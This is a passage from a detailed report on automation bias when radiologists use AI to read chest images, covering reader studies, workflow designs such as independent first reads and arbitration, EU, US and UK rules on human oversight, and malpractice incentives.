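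Wrong advice makes trained clinicians less accurate, and this probably applies to respiratory therapists too. Accuracy fell among the lung specialists in Das and colleagues' study and among the hospital clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested on respiratory failure. Therapists who look at chest X-rays in intensive care have less training in reading them than radiologists do, and there is no reason to expect them to be better at resisting a wrong label.

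Monitoring ventilators is more like Skitka's flight simulator task than like reading an X-ray, because a therapist with 16 patients also depends on alarms to know where to go. Therapists will probably make some omission errors when an alarm fails to sound, although as professionals they may do better than the students in her study.

The estimate that specialists follow about one in three wrong AI suggestions comes from image interpretation and should not be applied to respiratory therapy. When interpreting images, accepting the AI's answer usually takes less effort than disputing it. Accepting advice to wean a patient from a ventilator means more work and a visible risk to the patient, so therapists may be more inclined to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. They also find out sooner if they were wrong, because a patient who cannot cope with less support will often show it within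 minutes. With a closed-loop ventilator, accepting the AI's decision is again easier, since the treatment continues unless somebody decides to stop it.

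## Which working arrangements keep the clinician's judgement independent?

The best-supported way to protect independent judgement is to have clinicians record their own reading before they see the AI's. Clinicians who do this follow the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong, so their accuracy does not reliably improve. Hospitals could also require clinicians to give reasons, plant test cases, monitor overrides or protect reading time, but there is little direct evidence for any of these in lung imaging.

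Clinicians who judge independently can still judge poorly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on complex sepsis cases in intensive care, doctors working without AI chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. Any arrangement that separates clinicians from the AI therefore still has to let the AI's correct findings reach them.

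### Reading first or reading together

In concurrent reading, the AI's marks affect a radiologist's search from the start. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, measured changes in reading time, in how soon radiologists first looked at an abnormality and in how much of the lungs they looked at. With an independent first read, the radiologist finishes her own search before any marks appear.

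*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders by having 19 veterinary radiologists each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while eight answered alone, then saw the output and could revise their answers. The rows that depend on whether the AI was right cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

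| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were less influenced by it in both directions. The experiment was too small to show whether the differences in accuracy were real. Answering first did not measurably lengthen the reading, but individual speeds varied too much to rule out a difference. The two groups' median times per image were 139 and 152 seconds. Order hardly mattered for findings that needed urgent care, which the two groups reported 67% and 65% of the time when the AI flagged them.

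Those who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers on which the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90%), so they probably rejected many useful corrections. A first read can protect against automation bias but still lead to under-reliance, because people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given.

In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, one with 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans and one with 44 cardiology specialists and trainees reading heart tracings. Both groups were more accurate on average when they saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement, which is the opposite of what supporters of having the clinician read first would expect.

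The knee result depends largely on heat maps. Without them, the more experienced radiologists scored 85% in either order, and the less experienced scored 84% when they read first and 81% when the AI came first. Radiologists who read first scored lower only when a heat map accompanied the AI's answer. The gap was much larger for the heart tracings, where experts scored 68% when they read first and 82% when the AI came first. But different people worked in each order, and the researchers measured unaided accuracy only in the group that read first, so they could not check that the groups were equally skilled. They still recommend regular periods of reading first, so that hospitals can spot any loss of skill.

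In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a language model. Average scores were 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

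The researchers also noticed that when doctors pasted in their own diagnoses, the AI's supposedly independent analysis tended to repeat them. Software that marks nodules never receives the radiologist's opinion, but a language model that helps draft her report might. A hospital that wants a second opinion from such a model should get the model's answer before giving it the radiologist's opinion.

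For lung CT, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* found higher sensitivity with AI, whether readers used it during their first read or after it. In three studies of concurrent reading, sensitivity ranged from 64% to 72% without AI and from 80% to 84% with it. In five studies where readers used AI second, sensitivity ranged from 21% to 73% without AI and from 38% to 86% with it. The studies used different scans and readers, so we can't tell from these figures which order is better.

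Using the AI second added an average of 78 seconds per scan, although the results are compatible with anything from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. If the average is right, a radiologist reading 20 screening scans would need another 26 minutes, enough time to read about two more scans.

In lung screening, the strongest argument for reading the scan before seeing the AI's output is that AI most consistently does harm when it fails to mark a cancer. A radiologist who has already searched the whole lung and recorded a tumour is less likely to dismiss it when the software marks nothing. This only works if she searches properly, and she may hurry if she expects the software to catch what she misses.

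Patients may also prefer the doctor to form a view before seeing the AI's. In the first of two experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, some participants said without prompting that they wanted this.

### How staff used the tool in five English departments

A first read is not independent if the worklist has already shown the AI's answer. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* that the software's result could appear as a "yes" or "no" in a worklist column in the LungIMPACT trial. They visited the trial's five departments and conducted 34 interviews with staff between September 2022 and January 2024.

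Such a label, though meant to save time, can also determine which software radiologists use to read a mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in German breast screening who read all the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. They switched partly because marks were hard to share between the two viewers when colleagues later met to discuss suspicious cases.

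For trainees, an alert also removes a chance to practise. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that when software moves an urgent scan to the top of the list, the trainee can no longer look at it without knowing that something is probably wrong. Hiding the label would help only partly, because the scan's position gives the same hint. A hospital could mix some routine scans in with the urgent ones, though this would cause short delays.

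Staff in the English departments saw the tool as a safety net. One consultant told Stavropoulou and colleagues that it might catch something a radiologist would "walk past because you get a phone call midway through reading a case". Another pointed out that a radiologist also considers the patient's age and history, whereas the tool only flags that "there's a blob there". The staff's main complaint was that it flagged too much, which could lead to more CT scans.

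Radiographers tended to go along with the AI when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm. Stavropoulou and colleagues attribute this to accountability. Training had stressed that staff remained responsible for their reports, and a radiographer who overrules a flag takes a more visible risk than one who recommends another scan. Reminding clinicians of their responsibility may therefore make them more cautious but not more independent. In Skitka's flight experiments, telling students they had to verify everything did not reduce their errors either.

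The interviews describe an inclination but cannot show how often staff acted on it. The trial's results suggest that this inclination had limits, because reports and software disagreed on 30% of X-rays, mostly over findings that the software flagged but reviewers agreed were absent. Staff who volunteer for interviews may also differ from their colleagues. Still, the interviews suggest that hospitals need to make overruling a flag as easy to justify as accepting one.

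### Sending disagreements to a second person

Hospitals could hide the AI's output from the first clinician throughout. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) tested a design in which software compares that clinician's answer with the AI's. If they differ, a second clinician makes the decision. Neither clinician sees the other's answer.

If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, this works like a majority vote:

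Accuracy = H·A + (1 − H)·A·H + H·(1 − A)·H

H is each clinician's accuracy and A is the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the AI is right and the second clinician agrees with it, and the third covers cases where only the first clinician is right and the second clinician agrees. If H and A are both 80%, the result is 89.6%, and 32 of every 100 cases need a second human reading.

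Accuracy was 87% for knee MRI, 89% for X-rays of bones and joints and 85% for endoscopy, higher than under the other arrangements tested. For heart tracings, showing the AI's output from the start gave the highest accuracy, 82%. The knee radiologists had worked only under the two ordinary reading orders, so the 87% appears to come from combining their answers afterwards. That figure does not show how they would behave if they knew a colleague would settle disagreements.

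The formula also underestimates how often difficult tumours are missed, because two radiologists and the AI may all miss the same one. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, an eye-screening study, similarly notes that human arbitration can correct the AI's mistakes only when the human readers do not make the same ones.

The best evidence from a working service comes from breast screening. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a programme in which two people read each mammogram first, and an arbitrator looked again if only the AI had flagged it as suspicious. The programme found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The AI could not have influenced the first two readers because they had already read the mammogram, though some of the benefit may have come from the extra human reading.

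The same review describes software that reads a radiologist's finished report, compares it with the AI's findings and alerts her only if they differ. Her first read would stay independent of the AI, and she would not have to review most of its output. But at the 30% disagreement rate in LungIMPACT, nearly a third of reports would trigger an alert. A hospital would have to limit alerts to differences that could change what happens to the patient.

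### Pauses and written reasons

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 online participants, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and replace it. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

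| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced steps helped people resist wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy was the same as with a simple explanation, and the experiment found no meaningful difference between the three versions. People tended to resist wrong advice most with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the safest version.

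None of the three versions required participants to give a reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, appears to cite the experiment as evidence for making users consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although the experiment did not test this. The case for requiring written reasons in radiology therefore rests on a plausible idea and indirect evidence from people choosing food.

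Asking for a reason only when a clinician overrides the AI could do harm, though many systems would do so to keep a record of unusual decisions. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions, right or wrong, when rejecting one meant typing a correction. A fairer rule would require a short reason for accepting or rejecting any output that changes the patient's follow-up. Asking for a reason on every false mark would mean more than 30 explanations in some screening sessions, and radiologists would soon paste in the same phrase.

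### Choosing an alert threshold

Taib and colleagues advise setting software to miss as few cancers as possible. This setting produces more false marks, so it works only if readers still take the true ones seriously.

Suppose the software flags 90 of every 100 cancers at a sensitive setting and 70 at a strict one. At either setting, the radiologist finds half the cancers it leaves unmarked. If she has learned from false alarms to dismiss marks, she might report only 80% of the cancers flagged at the sensitive setting, compared with 95% at the strict one. She would find 77 cancers with the sensitive setting and between 81 and 82 with the strict one. The sensitive setting would be better only if she reported more than 85% of the cancers flagged at that setting.

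A poorly chosen AI threshold can also cancel out the benefit of good human checking. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with a human as the first of two readers. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because its threshold produced too many false positives.

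The eye-screening study suggests treating the AI's threshold as an adjustable part of the workflow. A sensitive setting may suit a reader who rarely calls anything abnormal, while a strict one may suit a reader who already calls too many images abnormal. The study did not test thresholds chosen for individual readers. A lung service could first measure how many of the AI's true and false marks its radiologists dismiss, then measure again after any change.

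### What a low override rate can mean

If radiologists rarely overrule the AI, the AI may be very good, or the radiologists may have stopped checking it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) faced this problem when they studied the records of an American hospital system, where 389 radiologists read 117,063 CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs.

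The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or begun to defer to it. Some radiologists still rejected half of its positive results after years of use, while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients differed greatly, at least one of these groups was not using the AI well.

How often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts did not show whether they were judging independently. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's positive results. Agreement was 81% both for those who did so for 8% of alerts and for those who did so for 45%. The 8% group may have been ignoring the AI, while the 45% group may have been checking it closely.

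Follow-up scans were also of limited help. Only 3.8% of patients had one. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days were negative according to both. The original diagnosis could have been wrong, or treatment could have dissolved a real clot.

An audit can be more informative if it includes cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed. Suppose two hospitals each use AI on 5,000 CT scans to check only whether the patient has a nodule that needs action. At each hospital, the radiologist's report differs from the AI's answer on 100 scans. Experienced radiologists re-read all 100, plus a random 490 of the 4,900 scans on which the report and the AI agreed, without seeing the AI's output or the original report.

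| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 100 | 100 |
| Disagreements in which the radiologist was right | 80 | 80 |
| Shared errors found in the 490 sampled agreements | 2 | 15 |
| Estimated shared errors in all 4,900 agreements | 20 | 150 |
| Estimated AI errors in total | 100 | 230 |
| Share of AI errors that radiologists caught | 80% | 35% |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 2%, and they would look identical in an audit of disagreements alone. The random sample shows that radiologists at Hospital B miss most of the AI's mistakes. The estimates are rough because the samples contain so few errors, but Hospital B clearly has more shared errors (about 85 to 245) than Hospital A (about 2 to 70).

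The audit would require 590 extra readings, which would take about 30 four-hour sessions at 12 minutes a scan. LungIMPACT's reviewers re-read only the X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, so they could not have found the 33 cancers on X-rays classified as normal in both.

If the radiologist and the AI miss the same nodule, the radiologist was not necessarily inattentive, because the nodule may have been hard to see. If reviewers without AI find it easily, the radiologist could probably have found it too. The audit also needs a record of the first read, the AI's output, the final report and the software version. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, recommends rechecking measurements after software updates, which can change its performance.

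One small experiment tentatively linked deleting the AI's results to fewer false alarms, but a hospital that deletes them cannot run this audit. It could instead store them in a separate log, outside the patient's record, though nobody has tested whether that would make radiologists less defensive.

### Planted cases, training and time to read

A hospital can use planted cases to help find out why radiologists make the same errors as the AI. It adds archived scans with known answers to the normal worklist, including cancers that the software missed. It shows each scan to some radiologists with the AI's output and to others without it. If those without the output find many more of the missed cancers, the output is probably making the others less careful.

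Twenty planted scans a year would take each radiologist about four hours. If a radiologist found 15 of 20 cancers, her true detection rate could be from about 51% to 91%, which is too imprecise to rank individuals. Pooling the results of ten radiologists would give a more useful estimate for the department. The hospital would also have to keep planted scans out of real patients' records and stop anyone from acting on them. None of the lung studies described here tested this method, and radiologists who know about the planted scans may search more carefully than usual.

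Training on known failures has slightly better support, but in Skitka's experiments it reduced only commission errors. Ewals and colleagues could not show that their tutorial improved radiologists' decisions. Hospitals could teach with shared errors from their own audits, so that radiologists see real cancers the software left unmarked.

In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, the radiologist Kay Wu (2026) recommends that trainees interpret images before seeing the AI's assessment and discuss cases in which the AI was wrong. Without such practice, she warns, trainees may suffer "never-skilling", meaning they never develop some abilities. A consultant interviewed by Stavropoulou and colleagues similarly wondered how comfortable radiologists would be overriding AI if they had worked with it throughout their careers. These are informed opinions, and neither source measured trainees' skills.

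These arrangements all take time. Brady and colleagues warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the software properly. Protected reading time should help by reducing interruptions and giving radiologists time to check areas the software did not mark, but no study described here tested it. If a hospital introduces a first read without reducing the number of scans per session, radiologists may do that read faster and less well.

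### One lung nodule, from first read to signature

Elnaeem's guidance for ultrasound labels each recommendation by the type of evidence behind it. The table similarly labels the steps for a hypothetical first scan in the NHS lung screening programme, in which the patient has a solid nodule next to a blood vessel and a Brock score above 10%. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What happens | Tested or reasoned? |
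|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the scan | The worklist shows no AI result or priority label. | Reasoned |
| 2. Read alone | The radiologist searches both lungs, records a 7 mm nodule and proposes a repeat scan in three months. The system locks this entry. | Tested against concurrent reading outside lung CT, with mixed results |
| 3. Look at the AI's marks | The software marks the same nodule and a 5 mm one she had not recorded. She judges the second one real and adds it. | Tested in lung CT, where AI as a second reader raised sensitivity |
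| 4. Check the measurement | The software gives the first nodule a volume of 320 cubic millimetres. Its outline includes part of the vessel, so she rejects it. | Reasoned, though NHS England requires the check |
| 5. Give reasons | She writes one line on rejecting the volume, because it would have changed the follow-up. | Reasoned |
| 6. Settle the disagreement | A second radiologist measures the nodule without seeing either answer and also gets 7 mm. | Tested in other specialties, not for lung CT |
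| 7. Sign and store | She signs a report with both nodules and a repeat scan in three months. The first read, AI output and software version go into the audit log. | Reasoned |

The first read helps her catch the measurement error. The software's figure of 320 cubic millimetres implies a sphere about 8.5 mm across, but she has already recorded 7 mm. A 7 mm sphere has a volume of about 180 cubic millimetres, which is within the range for a repeat scan in three months. The software's figure would have meant immediate referral. The 5 mm nodule, at about 65 cubic millimetres, needs no extra follow-up.

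The second radiologist is the most expensive part of this protocol, so a hospital could reserve that step for disagreements that would change a patient's follow-up, as in this case. It should be much more reluctant to drop the locked first read, because without it auditors cannot tell which findings were the radiologist's own.

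## What do the law and the courts expect of the clinician who signs?

Most rules on medical AI place duties on the company that makes the software or the hospital that uses it. They generally expect a competent person to be able to overrule the software, but none of the rules described here requires anyone to show that clinicians catch its mistakes. The clinician who signs is mainly subject to ordinary negligence law, which lets a patient sue over careless treatment. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality more harshly if the AI had flagged it.

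### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, mentions automation bias. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, these systems include AI medical devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Software that looks for lung cancer should normally qualify as high-risk.

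Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the software company must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them to "remain aware" that people can rely too heavily on such output.

The Article sets no standard for how aware they must be. A company might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but warning students did not reduce their omission errors in Skitka's flight experiments.

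Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility. The company that provides the AI must make it possible for clinicians to be aware of the bias, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads and whether she sees the AI's marks before reading a scan herself.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the "necessary support". The Article does not specify whether that support includes enough time to check each scan. The hospital must also monitor how the system operates and stop using it if it appears to present a risk.

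Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for lung screening, where a missed cancer may be found only at the next scan a year or two later. After their chest X-ray experiment, Bernstein and colleagues suggested deleting the AI's findings to make radiologists less defensive. If the logs include those findings, the duty to keep them would also restrict hospitals that wanted to do this.

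The Act is more specific about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no equivalent requirement for a cancer diagnosis.

An employed radiologist has no separate duty under either Article, because the hospital is the "deployer", the Act's term for whoever uses the system under their own authority. A radiologist who runs her own practice could be the deployer.

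### A duty that starts in 2028, if it starts at all

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The original date was August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it, largely because the technical standards were late.

Even then, many products will be exempt. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model in the EU before that date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore install software in 2031 that never had to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline may cover systems for public hospitals.

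The duties could also shrink before they take effect. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where companies can skip parts of the AI Act because device law already gives patients equal or better protection. The Commission can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so the manufacturer's duty could narrow while the hospital's stayed the same.

In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed a carveout from the AI Act for medical devices. Very few of the Act's provisions would still apply to them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Medical devices "did not secure a carveout" in this year's changes to the Act, Morgan Lewis reports in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Several governments support the idea, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), and the European Parliament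 aims to vote on its position early in 2027. If the proposal became law in time, Article 14 would never apply directly to lung software.

Legislators could still keep the substance of Article 14 by writing it into medical device law. They did something similar this year for industrial machinery, moving it out of the main part of the AI Act on condition that the Commission add matching requirements to the machinery rules.

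Hospitals must already support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly, but this year's changes state that they need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty on companies and hospitals, but the Parliament insisted on keeping a softer version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

### Image analysis under the FDA's guidance

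The best-known US rule about letting clinicians check an AI's reasoning comes from a 2016 law that excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. This rule does not decide how the FDA treats lung imaging software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the exclusion.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, lists four criteria that software must meet to escape regulation as a device:

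1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

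Lung imaging software fails the first criterion. The FDA's examples include software that works out the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. Such software is a device whether or not a radiologist can follow how it reached its result, so the fourth criterion, the only one about over-reliance, does not affect its status.

The boundary is less clear for software that drafts reports. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that summarises findings a radiologist has already made and suggests a diagnosis from guidelines. If the program also finds or measures abnormalities on the image, it remains a regulated device. Breathing-test software could fall on either side. A program that analyses the curve of exhaled airflow is probably analysing a signal, while one that uses only the final figures might count as working from test results.

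The FDA also counts a summary of an authorised detection tool's findings as medical information. A second program that recommends follow-up based on a nodule tool's output might therefore avoid regulation if it met the other criteria. A clinician using both would need to check the nodule tool's finding as well as the second program's advice.

Earlier FDA guidance treated automation bias as a factor in deciding whether software merely supported a clinician. The 2026 revision removed that discussion, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The National Law Review reports that the FDA now considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under the fourth criterion instead, so some of the concern remains.

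According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the data it needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. This information could help a careful clinician, but providing it does not show that clinicians use it to catch mistakes, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to assume they do.

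Companies sometimes submit reader studies to the FDA that compare clinicians' accuracy with and without the software. These studies come closer to testing oversight, though average accuracy can be good even when clinicians miss some cancers.

### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. This rule seems not to cover most AI-assisted diagnoses, because a radiologist signs them. It might apply to a chest X-ray that software clears without any human reading it.

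Some systems fall between these two cases because they make most decisions automatically but require human input on some. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) describes software that sorts images into positive and negative and shows a clinician only the borderline ones. Patients whose images no clinician sees would have a stronger claim under Article 22 than those whose images a clinician reviews.

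A clinician's signature may not always be enough to avoid Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article for the first time, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a loan. By analogy, a malignancy score that radiologists almost always accept might count as an automated decision even though a radiologist signs the report. The analogy is uncertain, because a radiologist can examine the scan herself, while a lender may have little information beyond the score.

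Patients also cannot object to a hospital's use of AI unless they know about it. Van Kolfschooten finds it unclear whether health professionals must disclose every use. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but it excludes decisions made with medical devices.

### Permission to sell and permission to rely in Britain

The EU AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where companies that sell medical software must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* suggests that the EU's proposed device reforms would bring EU law closer to current British policy.

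Permission to sell a product does not mean the NHS should rely on it. NICE's 2023 guidance on chest X-ray software calls for more research and lets hospitals already using the software continue only alongside clinician review.

Of the bodies discussed here, NICE came closest to asking whether oversight works, because it looked for studies of clinicians reading with and without the software. It found none, so clinician review was a precaution, and NICE had no evidence of how many of the software's mistakes that review would catch.

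### What nobody has to measure

The table separates the main duties by who holds them.

| Who | Main duty | What the duty leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, EU (from 2028) | Enable users to understand, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias | Whether users overrule it when it is wrong |
| Software company, US | Meet the FDA's device rules if the software analyses images | How often clinicians follow its errors in everyday use |
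| Hospital, EU (from 2028) | Assign competent, supported staff, monitor the system and keep logs | Whether staff find what the software misses |
| Clinician | Take reasonable care of each patient, whatever the software displays | Anything that does not lead to a complaint or claim |

Hospitals can easily mistake having someone in charge for effective oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which is about businesses in general, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is watching it.

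The looser rules are defensible, because a fixed test of oversight might not suit every kind of software and small hospitals could struggle to run it. Companies and hospitals also know more than legislators about how staff use a particular tool. But the looser rules let a hospital comply without learning whether its radiologists have stopped checking the software's recommendations.

The division of duties also leaves it unclear who is to blame when a clinician accepts a wrong answer. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) asks whether responsibility lies with the clinician who did not check, the developer whose model was overconfident or the hospital that installed it without safeguards, and concludes that the AI Act does not settle the question. His example is a blood cancer diagnosed from bone marrow samples, but the same question applies to a lung nodule.

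### A missed brain bleed and 282 mock jurors

In March 2026, *Nature Health* published an experiment on how the public judges a radiologist who overrules a correct AI. The preprint is titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Its lead author, Michael Bernstein, also led the chest X-ray experiment with sham AI.

The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the patient's brain CT as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

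Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to decide whether a radiologist had met the duty of care to a patient. They randomly assigned participants to one of two versions, in which the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it.

| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Once, with the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
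| Twice, before and after seeing the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions. Participants were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan twice and missed the bleed both times, presumably because a second reading looked more careful.

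The experiment cannot show whether the second reading or the order of the readings mattered. Jurors might have been just as sympathetic to a radiologist who read twice with the AI visible both times. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but this radiologist had disagreed with it. Jurors may instead have thought that the radiologist dismissed a warning too quickly.

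An earlier experiment, which Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 under the title *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability*, suggested that people blame a radiologist less if they learn how often the AI makes mistakes. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) concluded that the way lawyers present data about the AI can affect the outcome of a case.

A hospital would need its own error figures to use this defence. In the LungIMPACT trial, reviewers rejected more than four in five of the software's nodule findings on X-rays where the software and the report disagreed. A radiologist sued for dismissing such a finding could cite that figure to explain why she had not simply accepted it. The patient's lawyer could answer that the remaining findings were real.

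### When agreement is the safer choice

If courts punish clinicians more for overruling a correct AI than for following a wrong one, a clinician who is unsure can protect herself by agreeing. Suppose a radiologist doubts a mark on an X-ray but thinks there is a probability p that the AI is right. If she considered only her own legal risk, she would follow the AI when:

p × O > (1 − p) × F

O is the clinician's expected loss from overruling a correct mark by the software, and F is her expected loss from following a wrong one. If O and F are equal, she follows marks that are more likely to be right than wrong. If O is nine times F, she follows any mark with more than a 10% chance of being right. On the disputed X-rays in LungIMPACT, reviewers accepted about 18% of the software's nodule findings. At that rate, following every mark would be safer for her once O was about 4.4 times F.

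Nobody has measured O or F for lung imaging, but O is probably much larger. Following a false mark usually leads to an unnecessary CT, while dismissing a true one can lead to a late cancer diagnosis with the AI's warning on file. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and radiology payments averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. These figures do not isolate cases involving AI.

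The pressure is different when the AI marks nothing, as the table shows.

| | The AI marks a nodule | The AI marks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist agrees, and the AI is wrong | Unnecessary CT, with little legal risk | Missed cancer, but the AI missed it too |
| Radiologist disagrees, and the AI is right | Missed cancer, with a warning on file | Unnecessary CT, with little legal risk |

A radiologist who spots a nodule that the software missed has little legal reason not to report it. But she may search less thoroughly because she expects less blame for missing something the software also missed. The legal incentive is therefore likely to lead to more follow-up scans when the AI raises a false alarm, and to do little to prevent missed cancers when the AI flags nothing.

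### Reasons to doubt the incentive

Some pressure to take the AI seriously may be good for patients. LungIMPACT included 53 patients with lung cancer whose X-rays only the software had flagged as abnormal. A court that expects radiologists to have a reason for dismissing an AI warning could reduce under-reliance. A 10% chance of cancer may also justify a CT on medical grounds, in which case ordering one is both legally cautious and right for the patient.

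Agreeing with the AI does not give a clinician a reliable defence either. She still has to take reasonable care, and a patient could argue that any competent radiologist would have seen the tumour without help. Clinicians often disagree with the software despite the legal risk, as they did in LungIMPACT.

The juror experiment also suggests a way to reduce the pressure. If recording a first reading before seeing the AI's output protects radiologists in court, they would have a legal reason to work in the order that best preserves their independence. But reading twice takes extra time, and more than half of the jurors still sided with the patient when the radiologist had done so. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, the situation in which automation bias most consistently harms patients.

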